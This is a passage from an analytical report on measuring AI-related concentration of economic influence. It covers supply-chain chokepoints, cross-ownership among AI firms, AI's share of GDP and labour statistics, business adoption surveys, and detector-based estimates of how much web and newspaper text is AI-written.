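The choice of the 36 starting points also shapes the result. The fifteen best-connected organisations in the network are all starting points. Snowflake ranks eighth, ahead of IBM, while TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is not in the top fifteen. The searches included Snowflake by name but not TSMC, so TSMC appears only when a document about another company mentions it. A search that started with 36 chipmakers would presumably have found different hubs. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage is best around large model providers. Their data also come mainly from English-language sources and leave out private deals.

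Their conclusion that concentration is rising is doubtful. The Gini coefficient and the share of the top tenth did rise between late 2023 and mid-2026, but the effective number also trended upwards, which points to less concentration. All three can rise together when a network grows. For example, a network might start with ten companies, two with 30% of the ties each and eight with 5% each. Some years later it might have 100 companies, ten with 8% each and 90 sharing the rest equally. The Gini coefficient would have risen from 0.4 to 0.7, the top tenth's share from 30% to 80%, and the effective number from 5 to about 15. The published trends fit a network that gained new hubs and many companies with only a few ties.

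The direction of the ties is more informative than their number. SpringRank, a method for ranking the members of a network, scores each organisation so that suppliers are as close as possible to one step above their customers. It works even when some ties form a loop. On supply ties alone, TSMC ranks highest, followed by the chip company Groq, three providers of computing capacity (Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN) and the chip designer Broadcom. The United States, India, US federal agencies and the US military rank lowest.

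This ranking is plausible, but it describes who sells to whom and doesn't measure how hard each seller would be to replace. GMI Cloud ranks above Broadcom, even though its customers can rent computing capacity from many other companies. A government near the bottom would rank about the same whether it depended on one supplier or could choose freely among ten.

### Chokepoints

Akimitsu treats each step in AI production as a separate market to find indispensable suppliers, arguing that a concentration figure means most when the market is drawn where substitution becomes hard. A chipmaker that lacks a certain machine can't use more electricity or better software instead, so the machine should have its own HHI. The machine's maker would hardly show in an average for the whole AI industry.

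| Step | Shares by | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models (OpenRouter, 20 July 2026) | Firm | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Firm | 63% for the top three | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Firm | 74% for the top three | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Firm | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors | Firm | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
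| Machines that print the finest circuits | Firm | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | Country | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

Concentration rises steeply from the models that people use to the lithography machines that make the chips. Akimitsu concludes that the public debate focuses on the layer where the problem is smallest. The contrast between models and lithography is too large for measurement error to explain, but some of the other comparisons are weaker. Using the OECD's higher figure for the three largest cloud providers would raise the index for cloud computing from well below 1,800 to above it. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter's data and has the same biases. The last row, for minerals, measures concentration by country instead of by firm. When Akimitsu counts the developers of leading models by country, their index is above 5,500 in 2026, compared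 with about 500 by firm, so part of the rise towards minerals comes from changing the unit.

The paper also explains why the Lerner index can miss a chokepoint. When the price of an input rises, the cost of the finished product rises roughly in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds about 0.1% to the chip's cost. But a chipmaker that can't get gallium at all may have to stop production. The supplier's power comes from being able to refuse to sell, so it can be very great even when the price is low.

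China used its large share of the gallium market to exert power over other countries when it put exports under licence in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. The price outside China then rose sharply. Competition authorities could do nothing because the supplier was a foreign state, and they also can't create a second maker of ASML's machines.

How long such power lasts depends on how quickly others can build a replacement. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing aluminium and zinc production could yield five times the current gallium supply. China's control of gallium could therefore weaken within years if someone pays for the recovery equipment, whereas a rival to ASML would have to master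 a technology that no other company sells.

Even an HHI near 10,000 doesn't prove that a firm has power over others. Akimitsu notes that a firm with a high share may not be able to raise its price if its buyers are also powerful, and a sole supplier with only a few huge customers needs them as well. Controlling a chokepoint also gives a firm only a limited kind of power. ASML could hold up the production of AI chips, but it can't decide what the finished AI systems recommend.

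### Rivals with the same investors and suppliers

An HHI treats every company as an independent competitor, but many AI rivals own parts of each other or rely on the same backers. Google competes with Anthropic, yet the relationships collected by Cen and colleagues show it investing in Anthropic in 40 of 48 months and supplying or buying services in 34. Nvidia has invested in xAI, sells it chips, and has negotiated an investment in xAI's competitor OpenAI. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which prepared training data for Meta and for its competitors Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

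The Cournot model shows why a stake in a rival matters even if it brings no vote. Suppose company A receives a fraction β of company B's profits. When A raises its price and some customers move to B, A gets part of the lost profit back, so it has more reason to raise the price. A's Lerner index goes up from s_A / ε to (s_A + β × s_B) / ε, where s_A and s_B are the two market shares. The HHI needs a matching correction:

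corrected HHI = HHI + β × s_A × s_B

If A and B each have half the market and A has a 20% stake in B, the ordinary HHI is 5,000 and the corrected one is 5,000 + 0.2 × 50 × 50 = 5,500. That 500-point increase is five times the 100 points that count against a merger in a concentrated market, even though the companies remain separate and their market shares are unchanged.

Common ownership is the related case in which a third party owns parts of several rivals. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Market power in the U.S. economy today* lists such holdings by diversified investors as one reason to think market power has become a serious problem, though it notes that no single reason is decisive. An investor with shares in two AI developers gains little when one takes customers from the other by cutting prices.

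A shared investor can also gain from competition between the companies it invests in. Nvidia earns its money from chips, so it benefits from a fierce race between OpenAI and xAI in which both buy more of them. Ties between companies can also loosen. By April 2026, press reports described the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI as no longer exclusive, and OpenAI also offers its models through Google's cloud. A shared investor is a reason to doubt that two companies are independent, but showing that they compete less would require evidence about their prices or decisions.

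Some of these investments are circular. Built In defines circular financing as an arrangement in which a supplier is also a major investor in its customer, and the customer uses the invested money to buy from the supplier. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends all of it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and a larger market share by revenue without any money from outside customers. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, warns that such loops can make demand look stronger than it is and distort revenue figures. They also make a Lerner index harder to calculate accurately, because a supplier can give a discount through a generous investment while the invoice shows the full price.

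An AI developer's dependence on an investor may come more from the contract behind the investment than from the stake itself. Quartz (2026) reports that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, has warned about deals in which chipmakers and large cloud companies take stakes in AI developers, and the developers commit to buying chips or computing power from them for years. A developer bound by such a contract can't easily switch suppliers, even if the supplier has many rivals. The bank adds that the terms are often poorly disclosed, so outsiders usually can't tell how long a developer is bound or what it would cost to leave.

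## Do economic accounts and labour statistics show influence passing to AI?

Market shares and supply ties describe the AI industry itself. If AI is also replacing people in work and decision-making elsewhere, this might appear in government statistics on the whole economy. These include gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year), the division of income between wages and profits, and surveys of employers and households. In the United States, they show a huge building boom, an AI sector worth less than 1% of GDP, and very little effect on jobs so far.

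### How national accounts record AI

US national accounts have no category for AI. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) uses hypothetical transactions to show where the accounts record AI spending. All three authors work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP.

In one example, a telephone company pays $100 for a custom AI system that answers customers, and GDP rises by $100, recorded as investment in software. In a second, the company builds the system itself, and the accounts record $50 of research and $50 of software as investment and add $100 to the company's operating surplus. In a third, a software firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. GDP again rises by $100 rather than $125, because the $25 was spent on an intermediate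 input, a service used up in making another product. The accounts attribute $25 of the total to the AI supplier and $75 to the software firm.

Even if the code generator did nine-tenths of the programming, the accounts would still credit its supplier with $25. Any saving on programmers' wages would raise the software firm's operating surplus, where nobody could tell it apart from other profit. Consumer spending includes what households pay for chatbots but not their use of free ones.

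No category in the BEA's tables covers AI alone, although the tables distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking. Brookings' *Counting AI* identifies further gaps. Companies usually record the cost of preparing data and reorganising work around AI as a running expense rather than an investment. When a software company adds AI features without raising a product's price, the improvement should count as a price cut, but price indexes are often too coarse to register it.

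### Why the data-centre boom adds little to GDP

Construction is the easiest part of the AI economy to see. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) puts US spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. The part of this spending above its earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Furman estimates that this extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

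Imports explain most of the gap. GDP is total spending minus imports, so it counts only what the country itself produces. If a cloud company spends $10 billion on servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $10 billion and GDP does not change. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports, which leaves a quarter of 1.3%, or 0.33%, close to the model's result. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise found that AI investment greatly boosted demand in 2025 but contributed less to GDP growth once imports were subtracted.

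By contrast, Fortune (2025) reported Furman's earlier, widely repeated calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software, only 4% of GDP, accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The calculation compares growth in this investment with GDP growth, and doesn't estimate what GDP would have been without it. Furman suggested at the time that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced growth in other sectors equal to about half of the boom's contribution.

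An effect of 0.3% is also close in size to an ordinary revision. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised its estimate of annualised growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, which is about 0.2% of GDP over a single quarter.

Because GDP subtracts imports, it misses hardware purchases that matter for studying influence. The Taiwanese servers add nothing to US GDP, but their owner now has $10 billion worth of computing equipment. GDP also excludes rising share prices, though Furman estimates that the spending they encourage brings the boom's total effect on GDP to about 0.6%. By his count, seven companies accounted for about 40% of the rise in US stock-market value since the launch of ChatGPT. Owning hardware and wealth is closer than GDP to what Dahl called the base of power.

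### One sector, two growth rates

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) try to combine scattered AI activity into one measure, "AI GDP". They imagine all American AI data centres and laboratories on an island that buys electricity and labour from the mainland and sells it AI services. AI GDP is the value of what the island produces minus the value of what it buys. Their estimate for 2025 has five parts.

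| Component | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Training and research, as investment in models | 109.6 |
| Sales of AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| Data-centre labour | −0.4 |
| **AI GDP** | **250.7** |

Furman's figures imply a total US GDP of about $34 trillion in 2026. AI GDP in 2025 was about 0.7% of that, or perhaps 0.8% of 2025's somewhat smaller total.

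The estimate of AI GDP depends heavily on assumptions. Korinek and McKelvey use data centres' electricity use to infer how many hours AI chips ran, and value those hours at rental prices. They then assume that half the computing went to training and research and half to answering requests, and multiply the value of the second half by 1.5 to estimate sales. Multiplying by 1.2 instead would reduce the estimate of AI GDP to about $218 billion.

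In dollars, AI GDP grew by about 145% in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey put its quality-adjusted growth at about 2,660%. The rates differ because the price of AI fell so fast. In their data, the price of a token from the cheapest model at a given level of ability fell by 97% a year, so a dollar bought about 35 times as many tokens. Models' answers also became 2.2 times as long, so a dollar bought about 16 times as many answers. Spending on computing grew 2.42-fold in 2025, so the quantity of answers grew about 39-fold (2.42 × 16). Training grew more slowly, which brings the average down.

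The adjusted series is a poor guide to the sector's size. At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 is $31 trillion, roughly what the whole US economy produces, but nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices. The series may also overstate how much more useful AI became. Korinek and McKelvey measure quality by scores on standard tests, and a model that passes a harder mathematics test may be no better at summarising a company's emails. Their prices come from OpenRouter, whose customers are unusual.

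The unadjusted series can instead understate AI's influence. Computer chips improved enormously over several decades, but their share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable because they also became much cheaper. AI's share of GDP, which Kulveit and colleagues propose as an indicator, could similarly stay near 1% while AI took over a large part of a country's decisions. Gallium likewise accounts for a tiny share of a chip's cost despite its importance.

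Korinek and McKelvey expect this pattern to end if AI becomes a close substitute for workers. Customers would then compare its price with a human wage instead of the price of last year's model. AI prices might stop falling so quickly, and the sector's share of GDP could rise abruptly. So a small share today is weak evidence about the next few years.

### The case for a satellite account

Korinek and McKelvey want their estimates to feed into a satellite account, which regroups official figures around a theme without changing GDP. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis already has several such accounts, which put the marine economy at 1.8% of GDP in 2022 and the digital economy at 10.0%. To build one for AI, statisticians would choose the relevant product categories, estimate how much of each is AI, and then trace the output, jobs and pay by industry.

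The measured size of the AI economy may depend largely on which categories are counted. An account that includes data centre construction would show a much larger total than one limited to chips, software and research. Estimating the AI part of each category is also difficult. Statisticians could buy private sales data or use the published accounts of companies such as Nvidia, but neither was designed for this purpose.

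The argument for starting now is that such changes are slow. Korinek and McKelvey point out that the proposal to treat research and development as investment took decades to implement. In June 2026 the BEA's director announced that the agency would release experimental statistics that year on the size of the American AI economy (Arora 2026). These cover AI production, including data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. Arora lists measuring how much people use AI and estimating its impact on workers and the economy as separate tasks. A production account would improve the statistics on resources but show little about AI's effects.

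### The labour share and the state's need for workers

A warehouse owner whose staff go on strike loses money every day the warehouse is closed. If machines do nine-tenths of the work, the owner can afford to wait. Kulveit and colleagues argue that workers in general could lose leverage in the same way. They argue that citizens could too, because a government that relies less on taxes from wages has less reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, is a rough sign of how much employers and governments depend on workers.

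If the labour share is 60%, AI replaces 2% of all wages, and owners keep the gain, the share would fall to 0.98 × 60 = 58.8%. In a $34 trillion economy, that drop of 1.2 percentage points is worth about $400 billion a year. This is far more than all of AI GDP in 2025, so if the AI sector were still that size, most of the gain would have to go to companies that use AI rather than those that sell it.

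The labour share can fall by the same amount without anyone losing pay. If AI raises output from 100 to 102, wages stay at 60 and owners keep all the extra income, the share is 60/102, which is also 58.8%. A fall in the share therefore doesn't show whether workers lost pay.

A fall of 1.2 points is also within the labour share's ordinary range of movement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure for US businesses fell by several points between 2000 and the early 2010s, well before generative AI. It also moves with the business cycle, partly because profits tend to recover before wages after a recession. BEA reports that corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026, almost as much as the entire AI effect in the example, and by another $206 billion in the third, both at annual rates. Wages probably grew as well, so the labour share would have moved by less than the rise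 in profits alone implies.

Several other causes can produce a larger fall. If companies with market power raise prices by 5% while wages and output stay the same, the labour share drops from 60% to 60/105, or 57.1%. Weaker unions and moving labour-intensive work abroad can also lower it, as can a change in accounting. For example, a company with $100 of value added might pay $60 in wages, including $10 to researchers. If statisticians start counting the research as a $10 investment, value added rises to $110, wages remain $60 and the labour share falls to 54.5%.

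The mix of companies also affects the labour share. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* cites evidence that companies using AI have lower labour shares than others but pay higher wages. If customers move to such companies, the national labour share falls even if AI has replaced nobody, and the companies may have had these characteristics before they adopted AI. The labour share can also overstate most workers' bargaining power, because AI researchers' salaries count as labour income. Very high pay for a few hundred people props up the share without giving other workers more bargaining power.

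Governments might lose little revenue at first. If a government collects 30 cents on each dollar of wages and 20 cents on each dollar of profit, moving 1.2% of GDP from wages to profits costs it 0.12% of GDP, or about $40 billion in the United States. Korinek and McKelvey worry about a much larger shift. Income and payroll taxes are the main source of revenue in rich countries, and a finance ministry that bases ten-year projections on conventional statistics would underestimate the risk of a collapse in taxable wages. They also say that nobody can predict how much a tax on AI would raise without knowing the sector's size and growth.

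If a government replaced lost wage taxes with a tax on AI computing, it could keep its total revenue unchanged and still become less dependent on its citizens, because most of the revenue might come from five companies instead of a hundred million workers. The share of revenue from wages, or the share paid by the ten largest taxpayers, would be a better indicator of this dependence than total revenue.

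This argument gives little weight to voting. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and can't strike, but politicians still court them. That seems a good reason to doubt that political influence closely follows the labour share. Elections might not protect people as well in a country where hardly anyone's work was needed, since today's pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs.

### What businesses tell the Census Bureau

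The main official measure of AI adoption is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 US businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives a rate of 24.6% for 21 September to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. Most of the increase came after early May, since the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports rates between 17% and 20% from December until then.

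Large companies use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six most recent rounds and found that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24% of those with fewer than 50.

Changes in the survey's wording make it hard to compare results over longer periods. Until November 2025 the survey asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag notes that the measured rate rose from 10% to 17% when the Bureau changed this to "any of its business functions". On 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and explained the new term in brackets. Willison points out that nobody yet knows whether this will affect the answers. Businesses that use a chatbot for routine tasks, such as writing invoices,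 might hesitate to report it under the new name.

Other surveys give much higher rates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, but about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Part of the difference arises because a count of firms gives a shop with two employees the same weight as a company with 200,000. Brookings cites a survey in which fewer than 6% of US firms used AI in 2018, or 18% when firms were weighted by employment. Employees may also use AI without their managers' knowledge.

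These rates don't show who controls the AI systems. A baker who asks a chatbot to improve an advertisement counts as an AI user, and so does a hospital chain that lets AI decide which patients to see first. The Census Bureau's adoption question doesn't cover which developer's model a business uses, whether a person can overrule it, or how long it would take to replace. The 24.6% of businesses that use AI might all depend on one developer or be spread across fifty. For detecting concentrated influence, asking businesses who their main AI supplier is and whether AI decisions take effect without human approval would be more useful than measuring adoption more precisely.

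The Bureau has twice asked businesses whether AI changed their total employment in the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that, of the answers in the survey of late 2025 and early 2026, 2.3% were that AI had increased employment, 2.0% that it had reduced it, and 95.7% that it had made no difference. The results two years earlier were almost the same. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also saw no effect on employment over the previous three years, though on average they expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by 0.7% over the next three. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reviews a wider range of evidence and finds small and mixed effects, with some signs of harm to people early in their careers.

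The agreement between these sources makes it unlikely that AI had displaced a large part of the workforce by early 2026. But to answer the question, managers have to judge what employment would have been without AI, and the same kind of comparison makes Dahl's measure of power hard to apply. Goldschlag expects their answers to become less reliable as companies reorganise around AI and can no longer separate its effect from those of other changes. Influence can also shift while employment stays the same. For example, the hospital chain might keep all its staff but have them approve whatever the AI proposes.

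### Fewer people answer the surveys

Only about 10 to 15% of the businesses that receive the Census Bureau's survey respond, which gives 20,000 to 30,000 responses per round. That is enough to keep random error in a simple national percentage to about half a percentage point. The low response rate is a more serious problem if businesses that use AI are more or less likely to respond than others.

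Suppose 25% of businesses use AI. If 15% of users and 10% of non-users respond to the survey, users will make up 33% of respondents; if those response rates are reversed, they will make up 18%. Statisticians can correct for known differences between respondents and non-respondents, such as business size and industry, but not for a difference in AI use. A constant bias would leave the trend visible, but a change in who responds could create a trend or hide one. Either error in this example is about as large as the whole increase recorded since November 2025.

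The Bureau withholds about 28% of the survey's state-level figures to protect confidential information. The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, covers more than 65,000 households but has no questions about AI, so researchers combine it with estimates of which occupations AI could affect. Its sample is also too small to follow a group such as programmers aged 22 to 25. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, adds that the household survey's response rate has fallen over the past decade, which may make it less representative.

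Wage records are less vulnerable to this problem, because employers submit them to state agencies every quarter. The Census Bureau links them to follow individual workers from one employer to the next, with a delay of four to six months. The records would show that an insurance company had cut its staff by a fifth, but they don't include occupations or show whether the company uses AI.

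## How much of what is published is written by AI?

A chatbot can write a news article at almost no cost, so economic accounts show little of AI's part in what people read. Researchers instead run detection software on large samples of web pages and newspaper articles to estimate the prevalence of AI text, which is the share of a body of text that AI wrote or edited. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 24% of pages on the public web in August 2026. Estimates from other studies range from 10% to 50%, largely because the studies count different things.

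### From flags to an estimate

An AI-text detector scores each text and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Some detectors, such as those of the company Pangram, learn from examples labelled as human or AI writing. Binoculars, an open-source detector, instead measures how predictable the wording is to language models, since AI text tends to be more predictable. A looser threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human writing.

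Two rates describe how well a detector works. Its sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags by mistake. The flagged share of a sample mixes correct flags with mistaken ones:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

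true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages and catches 90% of AI-written ones. If its false-positive rate is 2%, the true share of AI-written pages is (10 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 9.1%. If its false-positive rate is 8%, the true share is (10 − 8)/(90 − 8), or 2.4%. The true share can also be higher than the flagged share. If the false-positive rate is 2% but the detector catches only 60% of AI-written pages, the true share is (10 − 2)/(60 − 2), or 13.8%.

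False positives matter most when AI text is rare, because nearly all pages are then written by humans and could be flagged by mistake. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) gives the example of a web on which AI produces 5% of sites. If a detector caught all of them but also flagged 1% of human sites, roughly one in six flagged sites would be human.

The correction works for totals, but it can't establish whether AI wrote a particular text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. The author denies using AI. The detector's average error rate doesn't show whether it was wrong about this story.

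### The estimate for the whole web

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies billions of public web pages roughly once a month. The pages came from 71 crawls dating from January 2019 to August 2026. The researchers ran an open version of Pangram's detector on every page and Binoculars on pages with English text.

The 30 crawls from before 2022 provide a measure of false positives, because hardly any AI text was online then and almost every flag had to be a mistake. The Pangram detector's threshold was set to give a false-positive rate of 1% on test texts, but on web pages from before 2022 the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates trigger the detector. In tests of sensitivity on text known to come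 from AI, the detector caught 72% of the texts in one large English collection, but only 36% of AI texts in other languages.

These differences make a single correction for the whole web unreliable. Suppose the detector flags 35% of English-only pages and 35% of mixed-language pages, with a sensitivity of 72% for both. Because the false-positive rates differ, the formula gives a true share of 45% for the English-only pages and 15% for the mixed ones. Visokay and colleagues therefore grouped pages by language, length, type of web address and position in the web's network of links. They used one statistical model to estimate both the detectors' error rates and the share of AI-written pages in each group, so that uncertainty about the error rates widens the range around the result. They then weighted each group by its number of pages on the web.

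The estimated prevalence of AI writing in August 2026 was 23.6%, with a 95% range of 22.9 to 24.4%. Prevalence rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 33% on English-only pages and 17% on pages with no English. It was about 30% on commercial .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites.

The published range is too narrow to cover all the uncertainty. A detector may flag more pages because AI text has spread or because it makes more mistakes on newer pages, and the flags alone can't show which. Visokay and colleagues assume that error rates changed only once, after 2021. Variations on that model gave estimates of 22.3 to 24.2%, but a version with no change in error rates gave 27.7%. In a small pilot that let the false-positive rate drift gradually, the estimate for the end of the series fell to between 9 and 22%,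 depending on how much drift they allowed.

Using two detectors doesn't make the estimate much more reliable. In the latest crawls, Binoculars flagged only 8 to 13% of the pages that Pangram flagged, so the estimate depends mostly on one company's software. The model also puts prevalence in 2019 as high as 4.9% for some parts of the web, though almost none of that text can have been written by AI. The evidence that prevalence rose is much stronger than the evidence for its exact level. A version of the model in which prevalence never changed fitted the data far worse than any other version.

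### Central and peripheral sites

Visokay and colleagues also examined where on the web the AI text appears. They ranked sites by PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine. A site's PageRank depends on how many other sites link to it and on those sites' own PageRanks, so a link from a widely linked university counts for more than one from an obscure blog. The score can also be understood as the share of time a person would spend on the site if they moved around the web by following links at random.

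In August 2026, AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central of six groups of sites and 27.5% of pages in the least central. The most central group contained 0.001% of sites, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive, Harvard and the *Financial Times*. The least central contained 90% of sites, among them small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. The difference in prevalence hardly changed when Visokay and colleagues adjusted for language, length and type of address. The two least central groups held about 70% of pages and accounted for 79% of the increase in prevalence since December 2021.

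Much of the growth therefore comes from sites like those of the French roofing contractor and the Louisville dog-walking service in the sample. AI may have changed how these businesses write without giving anyone much influence over their customers.

### Why other studies give 10% or 50%

For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the same open Pangram detector on pages from the same archive. The detector flagged 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, less than a third of Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages a month later.

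One reason is that Bestvater and colleagues report the flagged share without correcting it for detector errors. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it also caught 72% of AI pages, the corrected share would be (10 − 1)/(72 − 1), or 12.7%. The two studies also set different thresholds, and Visokay and colleagues exclude pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They calculate that the detector would flag roughly 13 to 19% of all English-language pages. That explains much of the gap, though even the low end is above 10%.

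The highest figure comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* by Graphite, a marketing firm that helps clients attract visitors from search engines. Graphite sorted 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl by publication date. The share written mostly by AI reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two. It then levelled off, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later.

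Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors, each with a false-positive rate below 2% on articles from before ChatGPT. Correcting for error rates that low barely changes a figure of 50%. But Graphite tested how often the detectors caught AI writing only on articles written entirely by AI, not on AI drafts that a person had reworked. Many articles are now a mix of human and AI writing, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

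| Source | Pages or sites counted | What counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | Written or edited by AI | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages among these | Written or edited by AI | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages, July 2026 | Flagged, without correction | 10% |
| Graphite | New English-language articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI | 50% |
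| He and Govindan | Whole sites with English prose, January to July 2026 | Sites made mostly of AI text | 21% |

The most important distinction is between AI's share of new articles and its share of all existing pages. A web of 100 pages, 10 of them written by AI, might gain 25 pages a year. If AI writes half of the new pages, its share of all pages rises from 10% to 18% after one year and 23% after two, while its share of new pages stays at half. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 10% of pages overall, but in 35% of those published after ChatGPT's release. The Pew Research Center cautions that only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and that these are not a random selection.

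Graphite's plateau doesn't entirely fit the other results. In the imaginary web, growth slows as AI's share of all pages gets closer to its share of new ones. But Visokay and colleagues found that growth on English-only pages sped up, from 6.7 points a year before January 2025 to 10.8 points afterwards. AI text may have been spreading on pages that Graphite leaves out, such as product descriptions, or people may have been using AI to rewrite old pages. The detectors' error rates may also have changed. So far, the plateau has been found only in English-language articles with a publication date.

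He and Govindan avoid some of these problems by judging whole sites. They discarded pages with little continuous prose, ran Binoculars on 15 pages per site, and classified the site from the spread of the 15 scores. Errors on single pages tend to cancel out. On test sites, the method wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of AI-written ones. Sites made mostly of AI text rose from 2.0% of their sample in late 2022 to 20.9% in early 2026. He and Govindan call this a lower bound because open detectors often fail to recognise text from the newest models. A commercial detector that can recognise it would have cost more than 300 times as much.

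### Newspapers

Local newspapers have far fewer pages than the web as a whole but matter more to what people know about their town. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram's commercial detector classified 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, about 9% in total.

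False positives can't explain much of this, because the detector flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, a rate of 0.1%. But detectors sometimes disagree about which articles are AI-generated. Russell and colleagues ran a sample of articles through a competing detector, GPTZero, which agreed on 98% of those Pangram had classified as human but only 78% of those it had classified as AI-generated. Several of the paper's authors work for Pangram, which benefits when its product appears reliable and AI text appears common.

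AI use varied widely between newspapers. The detector flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The rate also differed by owner. It was 20.9% at Boone Newsmedia's papers and 13.4% at Advance Publications', according to the University of Maryland's summary of the research, *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*. It was below 1% at the papers of Hearst and of Nash Holdings, which owns *The Washington Post*.

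The figures by owner are more useful than the national average for detecting concentrated influence. One decision by a newspaper chain can change how dozens of towns get their news while hardly changing the national average.

Readers usually can't tell which articles involve AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles from different newspapers and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. In the July 2026 version of their paper, the count is five out of 100. They also fact-checked 100 articles classified as AI-generated and 100 classified as human, and found at least one invented claim in 41% of the AI articles and 5% of the human ones. This suggests that editors often published AI text without checking it closely. That is better evidence that decisions are being handed over to AI than the prevalence of AI text is.

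AI News Audit (2025) continues as a public website. In June 2026, it added articles published up to 12 June and switched to a newer version of the detector, but announced no new overall percentage. It also ran the new version on the 2025 articles. Any such series needs to do this, because a change of detector could otherwise look like a change in newspapers.

### Prevalence is not exposure

Prevalence does not account for how many people read a page. Exposure is how much of a kind of content people see. If half of all newspaper reading took place at the large papers in Russell and colleagues' data and half at the small ones, AI use would affect about 5.5% of the articles people read, compared with 9% of those published.

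PageRank gives a rough way to make the same adjustment for the web. Visokay and colleagues describe an estimate that weights pages by PageRank, as a stand-in for exposure, but don't report its value. Their other figures set limits on it. The most central group has 11.6% AI text and 30% of the total PageRank. Prevalence is 13.2% in the second most central group and rises steadily to 27.5% in the least central, which has 21% of the PageRank. The share of pages with AI text is therefore between 16 and 21% when weighted by PageRank, compared with 24% when every page counts equally. These limits are approximate because the PageRank shares are averages over the whole period since 2019.

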